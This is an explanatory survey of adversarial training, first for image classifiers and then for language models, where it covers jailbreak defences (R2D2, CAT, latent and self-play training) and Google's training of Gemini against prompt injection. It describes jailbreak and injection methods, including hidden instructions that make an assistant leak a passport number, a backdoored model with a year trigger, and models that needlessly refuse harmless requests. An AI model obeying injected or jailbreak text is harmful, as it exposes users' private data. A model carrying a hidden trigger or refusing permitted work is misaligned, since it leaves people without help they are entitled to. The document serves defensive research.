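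Some robust error may also be unavoidable because an attack can change what an image shows. The whole argument assumes that a change of 8/255 preserves the correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label them. The team classed 727 as invalid because too few of the four could recognise the original class. In some of these the object had become unclear, and in others it looked convincingly like an object of the wrong class. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three people from one laboratory are a small sample, but the result suggests that a perfect score at this ε would require labels that people no longer agree with.

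The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy is unavoidable for some data distributions, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable for photographs. With current data and methods, everyone who trains a robust image classifier still loses some clean accuracy.

### Why small networks give up

Robust training needs a larger network than ordinary training because the classifier has to separate the whole boxes of allowed perturbations around the training points, rather than only the points themselves. This can require a much more complicated boundary.

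Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a tiny network, whose two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, and repeatedly doubling its size. At ε = 0.3, small networks trained against PGD learned to predict the same class for every image, although they could learn to classify digits accurately with ordinary training. As the networks grew, the loss under attack fell.

The collapse is a reasonable solution to the min-max problem for a network with so little capacity. A network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of log 10, or 2.30, and no attack can raise it. If every other classifier the network can represent has a worst-case loss above 2.30, ignoring the input is the best solution. Someone whose robust training run is stuck near this value should therefore try a larger network or a smaller ε before looking for a fault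 in the optimiser.

### Why robustness needs more data

A simple classification problem shows why a dataset large enough for clean accuracy can be too small for robustness. Suppose each input has 10,000 numbers. In one class, each number has a mean of +1 or −1, and in the other class the signs are reversed. Each number also has noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

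With a single training example, each weight is its true value, +1 or −1, plus noise of size 5. This noise mostly cancels in the sum over 10,000 inputs. On a new example the margin averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. But an attacker with ε = 0.5 can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The norm ‖w‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the weights, which are mostly noise, so the margin falls by about 20,300 and the attack succeeds practically every time.

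Averaging ten examples shrinks the noise in each weight to about 1.6. The attack then lowers the margin by only about 7,500, and robust accuracy exceeds 99%. A robust and accurate classifier exists here, unlike in Tsipras's example, and the learner needs only more data to find it.

Schmidt and colleagues introduced this kind of model in 2018, and Wang and colleagues build on it in *Robust Alignment*. In this model, one example can be enough for high clean accuracy, while the number needed for robustness grows almost in proportion to the square root of the input's dimension. The additional examples don't all need labels, because a classifier trained on the labelled ones can label the rest. It will make some mistakes, but the noise still averages out.

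The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depends on the amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues found that with few training examples, particularly on MNIST, adversarial training raised clean accuracy because the attacked images added useful variety. With more examples, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

Most of the extra data for CIFAR-10 now comes from diffusion models, which turn random noise into images step by step. Bartoldson and colleagues compared seven generators of different quality and found that better images lowered the robust loss at every training budget. With the worst generator, extra computation was best used mostly for a larger network, because adding more poor images helped little. With good generators, network size and data should grow at about the same rate. For their record result, they mixed one real image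 with every seven generated ones, but a network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Networks with certified robustness also need more training data. In *LipNeXt* (2026), larger ones had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy until the training set included generated images.

### Robust overfitting

When training continues for a long time, adversarially trained networks get worse on test images, while ordinary networks usually keep improving or at least do not get much worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate that dropped at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the robust loss on the training images kept falling.

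They found the same pattern, called robust overfitting, on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset, with ℓ∞ limit | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust overfitting develops more slowly than catastrophic overfitting, and it affects PGD training and TRADES as well as one-step training. It doesn't show in the training loss, so the only way to notice it is to attack held-out images during training.

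The standard remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images for this purpose, and their ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust test accuracy, close to the run's best of 53.3%. Other common remedies did worse when training ran to the end. Cutout, which masks a patch of each image, reached 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, reached 50.9%.

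Much of the apparent advantage of newer methods over PGD training came from stopping at a good moment. With the same architecture and 20-step attack, early-stopped PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. A comparison is therefore fair only if the weights are selected in the same way for both methods.

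Researchers have proposed several explanations for robust overfitting. Too many parameters cannot fully explain it, because Rice and colleagues found that wider networks reached higher peaks before declining. The sudden drop in the learning rate isn't the cause either, since networks trained with smoother schedules still declined, only more smoothly and from a lower peak. Robey and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the attacker's use of cross-entropy.

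A shortage of data is a better-supported explanation for the decline. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, robust accuracy no longer declined steadily, although it fluctuated a lot from epoch to epoch. Combining the extra images with early stopping brought robust accuracy to 59.8%, the only clear improvement over early stopping alone. This explanation fits the theory that robustness needs more examples than clean accuracy, and it may partly explain why hundreds of millions of generated images help so much.

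### Attacks the network did not train on

A robust accuracy figure applies to one perturbation set, and robustness carries over to others only in part. Attacks also succeed less often when the attacker cannot see the model's weights. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had 50.0% accuracy under 7-step PGD using its own gradients. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attack used gradients from an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, just below its accuracy on clean images, when the gradients came from an ordinary network. Testing a robust model only with attacks computed on an ordinary one will therefore greatly overestimate its robustness.

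A network trained against perturbations up to a given size also resists smaller ones, but it may fail against larger ones. The MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 lost accuracy sharply just beyond that limit. It kept good accuracy under PGD attacks with an ℓ2 limit, which it had never trained on, though PGD may miss successful ℓ2 attacks too.

Adversarially trained networks can be less accurate than ordinary ones on images altered by natural conditions such as fog. In an example that Croce and colleagues provide with RobustBench, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 74.4% of images correctly in heavy simulated fog, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, but a network for a self-driving car that must cope with fog still needs to be tested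 specifically on fog.

### When the gain justifies the price

Suppose robust training lowers clean accuracy by c and raises accuracy under attack by g. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers and all errors are equally harmful, a rough calculation shows that robust training does less harm overall when q is above c/(c + g). For the 2017 network, c is 7.9 percentage points and g is 42.3, so the threshold is about 16%. For the 2024 leader, the threshold is about 7% when compared with an ordinary classifier that has 99.5% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, these thresholds fall to about 1.8% and 0.8%.

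Most image classifiers receive hardly any inputs from attackers, so adversarial training isn't worth its drawbacks unless errors under attack are very harmful. It is better suited to filters for banned images or malware, because people have an ongoing reason to deceive them. Even for these filters, the perturbations used in training should resemble the changes attackers could realistically make.

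The value of this robustness also depends on whether the attacker can choose the input. At 73.71% robust accuracy, the model still misclassifies about a quarter of test images under attack. That is a large improvement if each image matters separately, as when someone tries to get one particular picture past a filter. But an attacker who needs only one success and can try many different pictures will soon find one that works. The model's owner should also compare its clean accuracy with that of the best ordinary model they could deploy. They should check that they have enough data and a large enough network too, since robust training on a small dataset can reduce accuracy much more than the leaderboard suggests.

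Adversarial training alone doesn't guarantee robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares it with methods that do. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It works with any base classifier and certifies a larger radius when the vote is more decisive, but the guarantee holds only with high probability and each prediction takes many passes through the network. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how fast their scores can change. If the limit is 1, a lead of 0.71 for the top score guarantees that no ℓ2 change smaller than 0.5 can alter the label, and checking this takes a single pass. Other defences, such as filters that clean the input and detectors that look for attacks, have mostly failed once attackers adapted to them. Certified methods lose a lot of accuracy. In *LipNeXt*'s main comparison, which excludes generated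 data, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 108/255, or 0.42, is 49.0%, from a network with 71.6% clean accuracy. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained network with 84.97% robust accuracy at the larger limit of 0.5 and 95.54% clean accuracy, but its robust figure is only an upper bound.

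## Applying the min-max objective to language models

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer anyway. Since 2024, several groups have adapted adversarial training to this problem. They keep the outer minimisation over weights, but they have to rethink the perturbation set, the loss and the search for the worst case.

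### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD works on images because a small step along the gradient leads to another valid image. No valid text lies between two tokens, so an attacker has to swap whole tokens and check what happens. This makes text harder to attack than images, even though the attacker has far fewer options. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a request, compared with 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted variants of a CIFAR-10 image.

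Text also has no natural equivalent of ε. Adding "not" changes one token and reverses a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can change every token and keep the meaning. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore let the attacker use any input in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours. They argue that adversarial training on images makes a network's output smoother around each input, whereas training against jailbreaks restricts which outputs the model will produce. In practice, every training method still limits the attacker in some way, such as by capping the number of added tokens.

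A language model's answer also has no correct label to compare against, so a classifier or another language model has to judge whether it is harmful. The attacker cannot easily follow a gradient through that judgement. Many attacks instead raise the probability of a particular target answer, usually an opening sentence that agrees to help. This probability is a surrogate, like cross-entropy for images, and can mislead in the same way. A model may agree and then write nothing harmful, or refuse at first and then comply.

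Finally, a model that refuses every request is perfectly robust, in the same way as the small MNIST networks that predicted the same digit for every image. Training therefore also needs to reward useful answers. Needless refusals are the language-model equivalent of lost clean accuracy.

### Searching over tokens

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against a token search with a method they call R2D2. For a harmful request, let t be the target answer, r a fixed refusal, and p(t | x) the probability that the model gives t in reply to the prompt x. The attacker looks for the x that maximises p(t | x). The defender then changes the weights to minimise

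−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x) + ordinary loss on harmless conversations

The first term pushes the model away from the target and the second pulls it towards the refusal. The third keeps it useful.

The attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest token swaps, tries many of them and keeps the best. A full attack on one request takes about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters. Attacking eight requests from scratch before each of 500 weight updates would take about 1,300 GPU-hours. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and runs five more search steps on eight of them before each update. The idea of reusing old attacks comes from free adversarial training. To keep the pool varied, R2D2 restarts a fifth of it every 50 updates. The whole run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours.

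GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. These are different models, so the gap does not measure the effect of the training alone. The R2D2 model was more robust to every attack tested than Zephyr 7B, which was built from the same base. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, in which another language model rewrites the request in fluent English. On MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a standard chat version of its base model.

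### Perturbing embeddings

A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before doing anything else with it. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD-style attacks work on them. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to replace the token search. Writing e for the embeddings of the prompt, their method CAT minimises

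log p(t | e + δ\*) − log p(r | e + δ\*) + ordinary loss on harmless conversations

where δ\* maximises p(t | e + δ), and each token's embedding may move by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. They set ε relative to the average length of an embedding, at 0.05 times that length for the model Mistral-7B. A second method, CAPO, replaces the harmless conversations with a loss that compares the model with its original version and so discourages large changes.

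Ten attack steps take 20 passes through the model, counting forward and backward passes separately, while R2D2 takes 2,570 passes for each attack update. Xhonneux and colleagues put the total at 234,000 passes for CAT, 552,960 for CAPO and about 166 million for R2D2, or 299 times the figure for CAPO. They assume 2,000 weight updates for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues describe 500, so the real ratio may be smaller.

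The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 40 harmful requests and how many harmless requests each model answered. The AutoDAN attack evolves prompts from hand-written jailbreaks.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Same base model, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
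| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Training on embeddings protected these models against text-based attacks, but unevenly. PAIR still succeeded against Mistral-7B most of the time, and CAT did not change PAIR's success rate against Phi-3-mini. The models also became worse at conversation, with Zephyr-7B's MT-Bench score falling from 7.28 to 5.51 and Mistral-7B's from 6.74 to 5.81.

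The protection seems to come from the perturbations rather than from the extra training. For the small model Gemma, CAPO reduced GCG's success rate from 70% to 17.5%, but the same training without perturbations reduced it by only 2.5 percentage points. In a preliminary test, a single attack step worked about as well as ten. Xhonneux and colleagues checked for masked gradients by removing the limit on δ, and the attack then succeeded against every model.

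Earlier results on text classifiers were less encouraging. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, PGD training on embeddings raised a film-review classifier's accuracy under a synonym attack only from 20.4% to 26.7%. One proposed explanation is that perturbed embeddings don't resemble real altered text. Some methods therefore restrict the perturbation to mixtures of a word's synonyms, but the one tested reached only 23.5% accuracy.

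It is still unclear why the transfer works better for refusals. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies the question in a much simpler model, with linear attention and a linear embedding, that learns a task from examples in its prompt. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other developments from 2025. One is a result that training on added text of a certain length protects against quadratically longer additions. The other is MixAT, a method that adds some token attacks to embedding training and takes about as long as CAT.

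### Perturbing hidden activations

The attacker can also perturb the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features, so training there might remove a harmful behaviour more thoroughly. Split the model into a first part f, which turns the prompt into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an answer. The attacker solves

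min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), t)

which makes the harmful answer t as likely as possible. The defender then trains the model to refuse under that perturbation. They attacked four layers at once, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and combined this with embedding attacks. For Llama 3 8B, the attack success rates were:

| Training | PAIR | Attacker writes the start of the answer | GCG | Many examples in the prompt |
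|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
| Refusal training without attacks | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| With embedding and activation attacks | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Refusal training without attacks accounts for most of the improvement in the last three columns. It did not help against PAIR, where the improvement came from the perturbations. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. Training took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. In a comparison on Llama 2, R2D2 took over 700 times as many passes as the combined method and about 36 times as many GPU-hours. Sheshadri and colleagues still found prompts by hand that got past the Llama 3 model.

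Activation attacks may also reach behaviours that a search over prompts misses. Sheshadri and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training on prompts cannot correct this behaviour if the attack never finds the trigger, and could even strengthen it. Sheshadri and colleagues removed such behaviours without knowing the trigger by perturbing activations.

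### Training a second model as the attacker

A language model can learn to write jailbreaks through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. Searching for jailbreaks this way produces fluent text and shifts computation from finding each prompt to training the attacker.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have one model play both sides, a method they call Self-RedTeam. In the attacker's role it rewrites a request, and in the defender's role it answers. A reward model scores the exchange between −1 and 1, and the objective is

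min over attackers of max over defenders of E[ reward(prompt, answer) ]

They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt, where "safe" means a reward of at least zero. The defender could get a reward of zero by refusing every prompt, so its equilibrium reward is at least zero. The attacker cannot lower that reward by switching to another prompt, so the reward is at least zero on every prompt.

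The guarantee depends on the reward model's scores and applies only at the equilibrium. Training may never reach that point, since gradient steps in such games can cycle instead of converging. A model that refuses every request also satisfies the guarantee but isn't useful, so Liu and colleagues include harmless requests, which the attacker tries to disguise as harmful ones, and penalise the defender for refusing them.

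Self-play reduced the success rate of the PAIR attack against Qwen2.5-14B from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of a multi-turn attack fell only from 76% to 66%, perhaps because the training game has a single turn. Training only the attacker let it settle on one weakness of the fixed defender, and 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about three and a half hours.

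*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues against using one model as both attacker and defender, and against a zero-sum reward. A model that can write good attacks on request is already unsafe, so the paper's method, AdvGame, uses separate models. Under a zero-sum reward, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. A judge compares two answers at a time, because language models are better at choosing between answers than at scoring them.

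The AdvGame team ran new attacks against each finished model, with these success rates:

| Model | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

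AdvGame did much better against fluent attacks, the kind it trains on, but had no clear advantage against GCG, whose prompts often look like nonsense. It also used a lot of compute, up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours.

AdvGame's success depended more on scoring answers in pairs and using averaged weights than on training the attacker. On WildJailbreak, a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, 8.5% succeeded against the full version. This rose to 16.6% with an attacker that had learned only the required format, 30.8% when answers were scored one at a time instead of in pairs, and 49.5% when training examples were written with the current weights instead of a running average. On HarmBench's fixed prompts, leaving the attacker untrained made almost no difference (5.1% against 4.7%).

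### Measuring needless refusals

The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of harmless requests in the test by Xhonneux and colleagues, although its scores on standard benchmarks looked normal. Many of these benchmarks leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message in a real conversation. The model refused far more often with the template than without it. With the template, it refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while Zephyr-7B refused none. The problem also affected the CAT version of Zephyr-7B, which refused 217.

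Part of the R2D2 model's apparent robustness was a reaction to how requests were phrased. Most requests in the training data were commands, and the model learned to refuse commands. It would not tell a story when ordered to, but did so when asked politely. Some harmful requests also got through when phrased as polite questions.

Results for a single method can differ widely between papers. Sheshadri and colleagues found almost no needless refusals after activation training. When Liu and colleagues tested this method on Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. The two papers used different models and requests. Liu and colleagues used XSTest, whose harmless questions contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

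Reported results for Self-RedTeam disagree in the same way. Liu and colleagues report that their Llama model answered 93.6% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. AdvGame reports 72.8% for its own copy, trained with the published code and scored by a different judge. AdvGame's own Llama model answered 69.9%, down from 98.8% before training, but improved from 84.4% to 88.0% on XSTest. Testing whether a robust model remains helpful therefore requires several sets of harmless requests, including some written to resemble harmful ones.

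### Where the min-max description is exact

Part of the R2D2 and CAT objectives is a min-max problem in the strict sense. The attacker maximises p(t | x), and the term that pushes the model away from the target rises whenever p(t | x) does, so the prompt that maximises the probability also maximises the term. In R2D2, for example, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the term from 0.69 to 2.30.

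The attacker's and defender's objectives do not match on the term that pulls the model towards a refusal, because the prompt that makes the target most likely does not necessarily make the refusal least likely. The full objective is a bilevel problem, like fast adversarial training, and Danskin's theorem does not apply to it. Sheshadri and colleagues come closer to a true min-max problem, because their attacker minimises the defender's loss with the harmful and harmless answers swapped.

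These objectives fit the min-max theory, but their perturbation sets fit real attacks less well. A jailbreak that adds tokens makes the prompt longer, so it lies outside the set of perturbed embeddings for the original prompt, however large ε is. That set also contains points that no text can produce. A small robust loss on embeddings therefore gives no guarantee against text attacks, and the evidence of protection against jailbreaks is purely experimental. Bernasconi and colleagues list language models among the uses of min-max optimisation, but their lower bound is for smooth losses of continuous variables, which is closer to perturbing embeddings than to searching over tokens.

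A trained attacker replaces the maximum with an average over the prompts it tends to write. A penalty keeps these prompts close to ordinary text, so the worst prompt may never appear. Liu and colleagues' theorem applies to a zero-sum game, but their training adds rewards for correct formatting and for preserving the original request's meaning, so one side's gain no longer exactly equals the other's loss.

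In AdvGame, each side maximises its own reward, so the game is not a min-max problem. The AdvGame paper argues that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium if each player can set the probability of every possible text separately, which a neural network cannot do. In this argument, the defender's best answer can also depend on whether the original request was harmful, but a real defender has to guess this from the rewritten prompt alone.

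### Training Gemini against prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that will be read by an AI assistant that can act for its user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google tested and trained its Gemini models against such attacks. In the tests, the attacker uses a hidden instruction to try to make the model send them private information, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds if the model makes a forbidden function call containing that information, which is easy to check.

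The attacker does not know what the user and the assistant have discussed, so one instruction has to work across many conversations. This is the shared-perturbation problem, in which the maximum is taken outside the average. In every setting, at least one of three automated attacks on Gemini 2.0 without defences found an instruction that worked in over 70% of test conversations. Creating a highly successful instruction could cost less than $10.

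The team then tried eight defences that leave the weights unchanged, including filters and added warnings. It first reused instructions written against the undefended model, then reran each attack with the defence in place. These adaptive attacks did at least as well as the reused instructions in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence. The reused instructions worked better in the other eight, possibly because of an effect similar to masked gradients, so a fair test tries both and counts the more successful attack.

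For Gemini 2.5, the team also trained the model itself:

1. Generate varied conversations in which the assistant uses tools and has access to private information.
2. Run the automated attacks to produce thousands of hidden instructions that succeed.
3. Generate safe responses by adding a warning to the prompt, and keep those that carry out the user's request and ignore the attacker's.
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples, along with reinforcement learning, which does not need the prepared responses.

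The attacker exploits different tools in training than in the tests, which guards against a model that learns to protect only certain functions. In one published example, Gemini 2.0 leaks a passport number, while Gemini 2.5 detects the attack and warns the user.

The fine-tuning examples in step 4 come from attacks run before the weights changed, so measuring what the training achieved requires new attacks optimised against the finished model.
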